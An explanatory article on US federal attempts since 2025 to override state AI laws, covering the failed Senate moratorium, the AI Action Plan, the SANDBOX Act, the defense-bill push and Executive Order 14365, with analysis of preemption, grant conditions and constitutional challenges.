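# Federal efforts to override state AI laws after the 2025 moratorium failed: the AI Action Plan, the SANDBOX Act, the defense bill and the executive order

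## The failed moratorium and the AI Action Plan of July 2025

The US Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence, so most rules written specifically for AI have come from the states. Since 2025, President Donald Trump's administration and its allies in Congress have tried to set many of those rules aside, arguing that companies need one national policy. They are seeking preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Their first attempt was a multi-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Three more efforts against state AI laws followed within six months: the White House's AI Action Plan in July, an autumn push to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and an executive order on December 11. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September, was linked to the same campaign, but it would let AI companies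 ask for federal rather than state rules to be waived or modified.

### The moratorium

The ban, generally called the moratorium, began in the House of Representatives in May 2025 as a few paragraphs of the president's tax and spending bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered any computation whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision, so the ban would have applied to résumé filters as well as chatbots. It exempted laws that ease the use of AI, and general laws that treat AI like any other system doing comparable work.

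Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that allows only items tied directly to spending and revenue, so they turned the flat ban into a condition on federal money. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted the new version. A state would have to pause its AI laws only if it took a share of $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure. That money would flow through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program for internet access. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, warned that the Commerce Department could use the clause to put the whole $42.45 billion at risk, while Cruz's office insisted that participation was voluntary. A state could indeed decline the new money. But if it accepted the money and then broke the pause, the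 text that Cruz brought to the floor let the department take back "grant funds awarded" to the state, without limiting this to the new $500 million.

The Senate voted to remove a ten-year moratorium, although Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) and the employment law firm Fisher Phillips both describe a five-year ban. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, agreed on a five-year version over the weekend before the vote. It would have let states enforce general laws on matters such as children's online safety and the use of people's likenesses, provided these put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. But the Congressional Record (2025) shows that Blackburn's side left the deal and that Cruz withdrew the five-year text before any vote on it. Senators then struck the section it would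 have replaced. The Senate Commerce Committee's June 25 draft of that section had a ten-year pause, as Digital Policy Alert's *Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation released updated text* records, and Cantwell's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also calls it a ten-year moratorium.

The tally probably overstates the opposition. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025) lists Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only no vote, so Cruz voted to strike his own provision. He had just told colleagues that the five-year deal "would have passed easily" and suggested a voice vote to spare them a recorded one. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on July 4.

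### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, so a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Sometimes Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Otherwise, courts may find implied preemption when it is impossible to obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. Without a general federal AI statute, courts have little basis for finding implied preemption of state AI laws.

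Preemption can also set a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from demanding more than federal law does. A floor displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in place, as with the federal minimum wage. The difference matters in the debate over AI because only a ceiling produces a single national standard, while a floor could leave companies facing fifty sets of stricter rules. The moratorium was unusual because it would have removed state rules without setting any federal standard in their place.

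A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. A White House plan cannot preempt state law, and neither can a presidential order unless it exercises a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. Without such a power, an order can direct federal officials but does not change a company's duties under state law. Two days after the Senate vote, Kohler (2025) wrote in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that an assertive administration might try to preempt state policies through agency rulemaking. Kohler expected lawsuits if it did.

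A condition on a federal grant leaves the state's law fully in force, but the state can lose grant money for keeping it. The Senate's version of the moratorium worked this way, and so does the part of the Action Plan that deals with states.

### Which state laws, and how many

The state and local measures at stake in mid-2025, some in force and some still bills, were a mixed lot:

- bans on deepfakes, meaning AI-made images or recordings that pass for real people;
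- protections for performers' and broadcasters' names, voices and likenesses;
- child-safety rules for online services;
- limits on robocalls, and rules for self-driving vehicles;
- rules on automated decisions in hiring and elsewhere, among them New York City's bias audits, Illinois's notice requirements and the broader Colorado AI Act;
- disclosure duties for AI companies and their customers, as in California;
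- safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, which New York's legislature came close to enacting in June 2025.

Counts of the state laws at stake differed. Bloomberg Law reported that the consumer group Public Citizen had found at least 200 laws that the moratorium would have blocked. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number in force at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more proposed. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions. Public Citizen counted "automation-related" laws, and a term as broad as "automated decision system" can cover statutes whose drafters never thought of them as AI laws.

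### The case for one national standard, and the case against

The best argument for preemption is that developers cannot easily build a separate language model or hiring program for each state, so companies that sell nationally tend to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Voters in the other forty-nine states then live under a law they had no say in. The law firm Fisher Phillips, for example, advised employers to identify the strictest applicable rules on notices, audits and documentation, and to decide where to "standardize up".

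Supporters' next argument is cost. Tracking fifty legislatures takes roughly the same legal work whether a firm has ten employees or ten thousand, so the burden is heaviest for the smallest firms. TechNet (2025), a trade group for technology companies, told the White House in October that a unified federal approach would ease the burden of complying with varying state rules. Supporters also argue that China, with one central government, gains if American developers have to spend time and money on fifty regimes. Cruz said on the Senate floor that "Communist China" had "hated" the five-year deal, but he offered no evidence.

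It is hard to judge how much weight the last two points deserve. Nobody in the Senate's short debate estimated what state AI laws cost. The small-firm argument also fits a little awkwardly with the support of large companies. According to Kohler, Meta, Google and OpenAI invested capital and prestige in the moratorium. A patchwork of state laws may well hurt startups more, but the large developers had their own reasons to support the moratorium, since bills like New York's were aimed at makers of the most powerful models. Kohler also observes that states had mostly shown restraint because they wanted to attract investment.

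Opponents argued that there was no national standard to replace the state laws. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", citing its failure to pass online privacy legislation, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act. She said the states had acted. Kohler notes that privacy is the nearest precedent, and it supports her argument. Congress has argued for years over whether a federal privacy law should override state ones. That dispute sank the recent bills, and the states passed their own laws instead. Under a ten-year pause on state AI laws, Congress might have deadlocked in the same way, with the states unable to respond with laws of their own.

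Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines and included Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" a political nonstarter and helped organize opposition from more than 130 organizations and 260 state legislators.

The argument for uniformity supports replacing state standards with a federal one, which the moratorium did not contain. Blackburn did not reject preemption, but she said Congress must first pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy. The two sides disagree mainly about whether Congress should legislate before or after it blocks state laws. Supporters of a moratorium think state laws will do lasting harm before Congress acts. Opponents think that once the state laws are gone, Congress will have no reason to act.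 The privacy record favors the opponents, though it is a single precedent, and it also shows how long a patchwork of state laws can last.

### What the Action Plan provided

On July 23, 2025, three weeks after the vote, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a long list of recommended policies for federal agencies. Most of it covers subjects such as research, data centers, exports and the government's own use of AI. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a temporary, supervised waiver of specified rules. The plan discusses state law in a few sentences near the start, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation".

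The plan's central sentence, as archived by AGORA in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), sets out two aims that are in tension. The White House says the federal government should not let "AI-related Federal funding" go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but should also leave states free to adopt "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The trade publication MeriTalk saw "wiggle-room" in the second aim, but it gives more latitude to the officials judging a law than to the state. The plan has no test for "prudent" or "unduly", so officials can call the same law burdensome or prudent depending on whether they like it.

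Two instructions put this into practice. Under the first, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, is to work with agencies that run "AI-related discretionary funding programs". The agencies are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award money, and to limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". This must be "consistent with applicable law", so an agency cannot use the plan to ignore a formula that Congress wrote into a grant statute.

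Early news coverage made this provision sound stricter than it is. Lai (2025), in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*, reported that the plan urged the federal government to withhold funding from states with burdensome regulations. That is a fair reading of the opening sentence, but the instruction itself asks agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds and to limit funding if those rules "may hinder" a grant's effectiveness. This is still a low bar, since an agency need only think the harm possible.

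Under the second instruction, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and other communications networks, is to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties and powers under the Communications Act of 1934. Some state laws, such as rules on robocalls with AI-generated voices, are close to the FCC's work because it also polices robocalls. A law requiring audits of hiring software is much harder to connect to the 1934 act. The evaluation itself would not override any state law. To do that, the FCC would have to issue a rule or ruling under a power that Congress gave it, and then defend its action in court.

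### What it left open

A hypothetical grant shows how much discretion the OMB instruction leaves to those who carry it out. Suppose a federal agency has $20 million to give one state to bring AI diagnostic tools to rural clinics. State A has the better application, but it requires a yearly bias audit of medical AI and, in a separate statute, bans deepfakes in election advertising. State B has no AI laws.

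One reviewer could give the money to State B because the audits would use up part of the grant, while another could choose State A because audits catch faulty tools and so make the grant more effective. The deepfake ban doesn't affect clinics, so it should not matter if the test is the effectiveness of this award. But it is surely part of the state's "regulatory climate", which the agency must also consider. The plan does not resolve these questions, or specify whether the program officer, the head of the agency or OMB decides, or whether State A gets a chance to reply.

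Even the range of affected grants is uncertain. In budget law, "discretionary" money is money that Congress appropriates each year, which covers many programs. Grant officers use the term more narrowly, for grants whose recipients the agency chooses. An "AI-related" grant could be one that funds building AI systems, or any grant whose recipient might use one.

### From July to December 2025

In the first visible follow-up, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public in September which federal regulations stood in the way of AI. *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the request the first concrete action aimed at reducing AI regulations. The request did not cover state law, but TechNet used its reply to ask for preemption. The FCC took up its own task at the end of that month by including questions about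 state and local AI rules in a broader, nonbinding inquiry that sought comments on obstacles to building wired networks.

No published account from those months names a state that lost a federal grant because of its AI laws, but such losses may have gone unreported. The plan does not require an agency to disclose how it weighed a state's regulatory climate, so a state that narrowly missed an award might never find out that its AI laws had counted against it.

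## The SANDBOX Act and the attempt to use the defense bill

Cruz introduced his next AI bill after the July vote, the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), on September 10, 2025. It did not preempt state laws. Preemption returned to Congress in November, when Republican leaders tried to attach it to the annual defense bill.

### What the SANDBOX Act would waive

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would create a regulatory sandbox under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Companies would apply for relief from a "covered provision", meaning a federal agency's rule and any guidance, bulletins or FAQ pages attached to it. The term includes rules that Congress ordered an agency to write, but not the statutes themselves.

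State laws are not covered provisions, so a company with a waiver would still have to obey the Colorado AI Act or New York City's bias-audit rule. Section 702(o) only requires the director to coordinate with similar state programs, for example by sharing information and accepting joint applications. No state would have to relax its own rules, but a state that chose to could work with the federal program.

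Cruz released the bill with a five-part framework for Congress that ties it to the preemption campaign. He called the bill "the first step" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. One of the other parts is to "prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation", according to R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a favorable review from a free-market think tank. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported that his approach could preempt state regulations. The two aims fit together because a company freed from a federal rule gains little if a state imposes a similar one.

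### One application, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule requires new clearance for significant changes to such products. The company wants to retrain its software every week, so it applies to OSTP for a waiver. The application must identify the rule, explain the benefits of waiving it, and describe the foreseeable risks and how the company would reduce them.

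The director has 14 days to send the application to the FDA. The FDA then has 90 days to decide and may ask for one 30-day extension, so its deadline is day 134 at the latest. If it has sent no decision by then, the director must presume that it does not object and may go ahead. The FDA can also recommend changes that would make the waiver acceptable, which gives the company 60 days to revise its application and the FDA up to 60 more to review it.

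If the FDA refuses outright, the company can appeal to the director. Within 60 days, the director must decide whether the company has answered the FDA's concerns, and can approve the waiver despite the refusal. The director then has 45 days to supply a written agreement setting out the company's duties. A refusal followed by a successful appeal could therefore take 239 days of official time, about eight months, plus the time the company spends writing its appeal.

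The waiver takes effect only when the company has signed the agreement with both the director and the head of the FDA. The bill does not specify what happens if the director overrules an agency head who then declines to sign.

Once the waiver is in force, the company must report within 72 hours any harm to a consumer's health or safety, economic damage, or unfair or deceptive trade practice. As long as the company keeps to the agreement, the FDA cannot fine it or suspend its license for breaking the waived rule. Consumers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a remedy such as a court order. The clause protecting those suits does not mention punitive damages.

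A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times, for ten years in all. The FDA has no formal role in renewals. The director must grant them unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and cannot fix the violation.

### The director's own applications and the repeal votes

The director could apply to waive any covered rule without waiting for a company to apply, if the director believed the waiver would advance the development or use of AI in the United States. If the agency refused, the director would write a statement answering its objections and then judge whether that statement was good enough. Any company could apply to use the resulting waiver, so one decision could loosen a rule for a whole industry.

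Temporary waivers could also lead to permanent repeal. Soon after May 1 each year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and any member could introduce a resolution to do so. Committees would have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the resolution, and the House would debate it for no more than two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to take it up. But the bill sets no limit on Senate debate over final passage, so 41 senators could probably block a repeal.

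### Critics and supporters

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". "Broad" is accurate because the bill covers rules from nearly every federal agency, including independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a product qualifies if it uses AI even "in part". By late 2026 that includes a great deal of ordinary software. The National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing S.2750* warns that waivers could last up to a decade, which is correct if a company obtains every renewal.

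The objection to the director's power over agencies is also sound, because a White House official could overrule the experts who wrote a rule. Presumed consent is less of a problem than it first appears. An understaffed agency that missed a deadline could lose its chance to object, but the director would not have to grant the waiver, and the agency's head would still be a party to the written agreement.

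Favoritism is harder to assess. The OSTP director serves the president, and could overturn a refusal for one company and uphold it for a competitor. The bill does not require equal treatment of similar applicants. But OSTP would have to publish its criteria for judging risk after taking public comment, and name every recipient in a yearly report to Congress. Courts could review an agency's written decisions, but the bill's list of reviewable actions does not mention waivers that take effect because an agency did not respond.

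Supporters include the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. They argue that companies would test products under supervision instead of waiting years for agencies to update old rules. Cruz told a hearing that the program would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe" within "guardrails for safety and accountability", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. As guardrails, companies would have to reduce risks, report incidents and tell the public that they were in the program.

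The bill's safeguards also have gaps. Agencies would weigh a product's benefits against three risks: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so a family that lost its savings to a faulty investment program might not count. It does not name discrimination or loss of privacy. Companies are supposed to offer their products "on a limited basis", but the bill sets no maximum number of customers.

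Cruz's committee also argued that reports from the sandbox would inform Congress about which rules to keep. Companies would report on risks, incidents and benefits three times during the first two years. These reports would probably teach lawmakers something, but the companies would be assessing themselves. The director would also have to explain to Congress each year why every waived rule, and every rule an agency had refused to waive, should be amended or repealed, whatever the tests had found.

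The proposed sandbox is also much broader than its precedents, since it would cover every federal agency. The committee's announcement cites Britain's 2016 sandbox as a model for the first American ones, but describes it as "narrowly tailored" to financial technology. Letting an agency's refusal stand, subject to court review, would remove the most serious objection and keep nearly everything supporters say they want.

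Congress has not passed the bill. In mid-2026 the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. There was no public sign of movement by early December. This is a poor result for Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that has the bill and whom *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) described as perhaps the Senate's most influential policymaker on AI. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

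The SANDBOX Act did not pass, but Congress continued to consider the idea. In August 2026, civil rights, labor and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

### Why supporters of preemption chose the defense bill

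Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. A member who objects to one of these measures has to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it.

A defense bill could also override state laws directly, which July's budget bill could not do. But a defense bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, while a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Republicans had 53 seats, so some Democrats would have to accept preemption, or at least not object to it enough to vote against the defense bill.

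Supporters of preemption also started late. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the House and Senate had both passed their versions of the bill without it. Supporters now had to add it to the compromise text that the two Armed Services Committees were negotiating.

### The push in November 2025

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 19, Republicans were "again shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana was trying to add it to the defense bill. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led the wider effort with support from Republican congressional leaders, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital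 firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

That month, Trump publicly called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" on his social media platform and told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". A draft executive order against state AI laws was circulating at the same time. Republican leaders asked him to delay the order while they worked on the defense bill, according to a news article reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

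Nobody made the proposed text public. MacKenzie wrote that Scalise had released neither the wording nor a summary of the measure's scope or length. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), published on December 4 after the attempt had failed, still did not report the proposed wording.

Reports of the provision's scope were vague. Bloomberg described a provision that would have halted emerging state efforts to hold companies accountable for harm caused by AI products, and said some proposals circulating in Congress would have replaced those efforts with "a narrow set of federal standards". Other reports described a broad moratorium. A bare moratorium would have repeated July's proposal, while federal standards would have begun to answer the main objection to it. Without a text, it is impossible to know which one the negotiators were discussing,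 or whether they had settled on either.

### The opposition

State officials from both parties objected. In a joint statement quoted by S&P Global (2025), the leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, a Democrat from Illinois and a Republican from Montana, opposed overriding state AI laws "whether through executive action or legislation" and asked for "partnership, not preemption". aggregoctt's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, names two Republican governors among the opponents, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, defended Texas's laws on AI and privacy, and cited the National Association of Attorneys General as evidence that dozens of state attorneys general support such laws.

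The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any preemption language in the defense bill. It counted 38 states that had adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025. A November 26 letter from Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, cited the example of Republican-led Utah, which had passed disclosure rules for generative AI and later addressed mental health chatbots. Republican critics of preemption included Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia.

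Some objections were to the method. Public Citizen's *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* called it "highly inappropriate" to use a must-pass defense bill for a measure that had nothing to do with defense. The complaint was fair for a provision that no one outside the negotiations could read, though Congress adds unrelated measures to the NDAA every year and members of both parties benefit.

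### The defeat, and the reasons for it

The attempt failed on December 2. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters that the White House was looking for language that "preserves states' rights", but that "both sides are kind of dug in". Scalise then said the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", and that Republicans were looking for another place for it.

Opponents kept up the pressure in a December 3 letter to House leaders, warning that a broad moratorium would wipe out state and local protections for women and girls against AI-facilitated harassment and abuse (Office of Rep. Ross, 2025). They also asked the leaders not to put one into any other unrelated bill. The House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text on the night of Sunday, December 7. It ran to more than 3,000 pages and did not include preemption, MeriTalk reported.

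The negotiators' explanations mostly concern votes. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said of the proposal, "It doesn't have enough support." In remarks that PYMNTS reprinted, Scalise described the NDAA as a bill on which "you have to build a separate coalition", which suggests he feared preemption would lose the defense bill votes it needed. Bloomberg's story also reports resistance from members of the defense committees in both chambers, whose agreement Scalise and Sacks needed.

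Other explanations came from outside the negotiations. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers with the defeat (MacKenzie, *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*). His group was part of the opposition, so he had reason to credit it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that this defeat might hurt the industry more than the one in July.

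Unlike the moratorium, the NDAA proposal never came to a vote, so nobody knows how many members would have accepted preemption with real federal standards attached. Still, a White House adviser, the president and the leaders of the majority party could not get preemption into a bill that was almost certain to pass. Public opposition, the 60-vote threshold and the late start probably all contributed, but it is unclear from the public record which mattered most. Secrecy must also have made it harder to win over wavering members, who had no federal standard to cite when their governors complained.

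### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The next year's NDAA gave supporters of preemption another chance. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 12, as MeriTalk reported. On the same day, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a separate draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

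Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the fiscal 2027 defense bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). That exemption is separate from preempting state AI laws, and no attempt to add preemption to the bill had come to light by early December. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The lack of any reported attempt up to that point is only weak evidence that there would be none, because the 2025 push became public only after both chambers had passed their bills.

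## The executive order of December 2025: what it says and its legal grounds

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025, nine days after Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill. The order directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, withhold grants from states that keep those laws, and look for ways to override the laws under existing federal statutes. It does not itself preempt any state law.

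### The leaked draft

A draft of the order had leaked on November 19. The copy in *Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assigns agencies almost the same tasks as the signed order, but its tone is harsher. The draft said that SB 53, California's disclosure law for developers of the most powerful models, rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It also blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that some companies were stoking fear to get rules that suited them.

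The signed order leaves out both passages and criticizes only Colorado's law by name. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the think tank LawAI, Bullock (2025) thought this made federal action against SB 53 and similar laws "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain". The White House also added exceptions to the section on legislation and told agencies to consult its AI adviser, David Sacks, when they review their grants.

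### What agencies have to do, and when

The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns these tasks:

| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
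| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Issue a notice on who can receive remaining BEAD money | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Decide whether they can attach AI conditions to discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | FCC | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its evaluation |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deceptive practices and AI | March 11, 2026 |
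| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | None |

The Commerce Department must identify state AI laws that are "onerous", a term the order does not define, and that conflict with federal policy. The order states that policy in one sentence, which is to keep America's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, the department must list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. It can also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

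A state becomes ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the roughly $21 billion left after states funded their network construction, only if Commerce's evaluation identifies one of the state's laws as onerous. The FCC's 90-day period also starts only when Commerce publishes the evaluation. If Commerce had met its March 11 deadline, the FCC would have had until June 9.

The AI Litigation Task Force can sue, without waiting for Commerce, over any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy and that the attorney general considers unlawful. When the draft order leaked, Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that the Justice Department could bring some of these suits without an order.

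Grant agencies can also act before Commerce publishes anything. Section 5(b) directs them to consider denying discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless the state signs a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while it has the grant. These laws include any that the task force has challenged, so a state could lose a grant because the Justice Department had sued it, before any judge had ruled. The AI Action Plan didn't go as far. It called on agencies to weigh a state's AI rules but did not mention such agreements.

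### The exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation

Section 8(b) bars the White House advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. They can add other topics to this list.

These exceptions do not limit the lawsuits or the funding conditions. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to verify users' ages and publish reports on conversations about self-harm. The advisers could not ask Congress to preempt that law, because it is a child safety measure. But Commerce could still list it as onerous, the task force could sue, and the state could lose grants.

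Some conservative commentators thought agencies would leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock doubts agencies could do so consistently, because "child safety" is a broad term and legislators could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws. The exceptions also do not bind Congress, which can pass a broader or narrower law than the White House recommends, or none at all.

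The order gives agencies no new legal powers, so each step depends on existing ones. The administration's strongest options are probably conditions on grants and free-speech challenges to particular disclosure rules. Its Commerce Clause suits are weaker, and the FCC and FTC have the weakest grounds for overriding state law.

### Free-speech challenges to disclosure laws

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to say in advertisements that clients who lost might owe court costs. States have since had considerable freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts about their services. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions. It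 held that the more lenient *Zauderer* standard did not apply because the notices were about services the clinics did not provide and a subject as controversial as abortion.

The administration's best argument comes from two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sided with the social media company X in its challenge to a requirement that it report how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing whether their products could expose children to harmful material. The court applied the First Amendment even though the state had promised to keep those assessments confidential. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, suggests that AI disclosure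 laws could burden speech in a similar way.

States can reply that many AI disclosure rules require developers to disclose facts. A developer that reports a safety incident, or publishes the testing procedure it already follows, is describing its own product and conduct. Bullock notes that SB 53 requires the kind of safety protocols that every leading developer already writes and publishes. The two Ninth Circuit cases also involved judgments about what users could say or see online, a more sensitive subject than product testing.

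A rule that requires a developer to predict whether its model might discriminate or cause a catastrophe is therefore easier to challenge in court than one that requires it to report incidents. A court could strike down one requirement and leave the rest of a law in force. The free-speech right also belongs to the developer, so the Justice Department would have a stronger legal position supporting a company's lawsuit than filing its own.

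### Lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this power also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. Even a law that treats both alike may not unduly burden interstate commerce (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), such a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

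*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these suits harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in tight confinement, even if the farm was in another state. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit 5–4 (SCOTUSblog, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). The majority held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how companies do business elsewhere.

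The justices' disagreement about the *Pike* test gives the administration some room to argue. Six wanted to keep the test. The four dissenters thought the producers should be allowed to pursue their claim, citing an alleged 9.2 percent rise in production costs. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the alleged burden was substantial, but thought judges had no way to weigh it against the moral value of treating pigs humanely. Five justices therefore accepted that a neutral law could impose a substantial burden by raising costs in other states, even though the producers lost.

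The administration's best argument is that some AI developers, unlike pork producers, cannot avoid a state's rules by leaving its market. A farmer can keep separate herds or stop selling to California. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a developer who releases a model for anyone to download cannot control where others use it. A New York law covering models deployed in the state could therefore reach a developer with no customers there. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, also describes such laws as among the more vulnerable to challenge. It cites a 2025 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in sales outside the state. Courts may not extend that ruling on prices to safety or disclosure rules.

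The same memo warns that a *Pike* claim is unlikely to succeed if a company can block or adapt its product by location. Most chatbot companies can do this because users reach their models through the companies' own servers. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* makes this the main argument against the executive order. Courts once assumed that websites could not tell which state a visitor was in. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it helps the states only by analogy.

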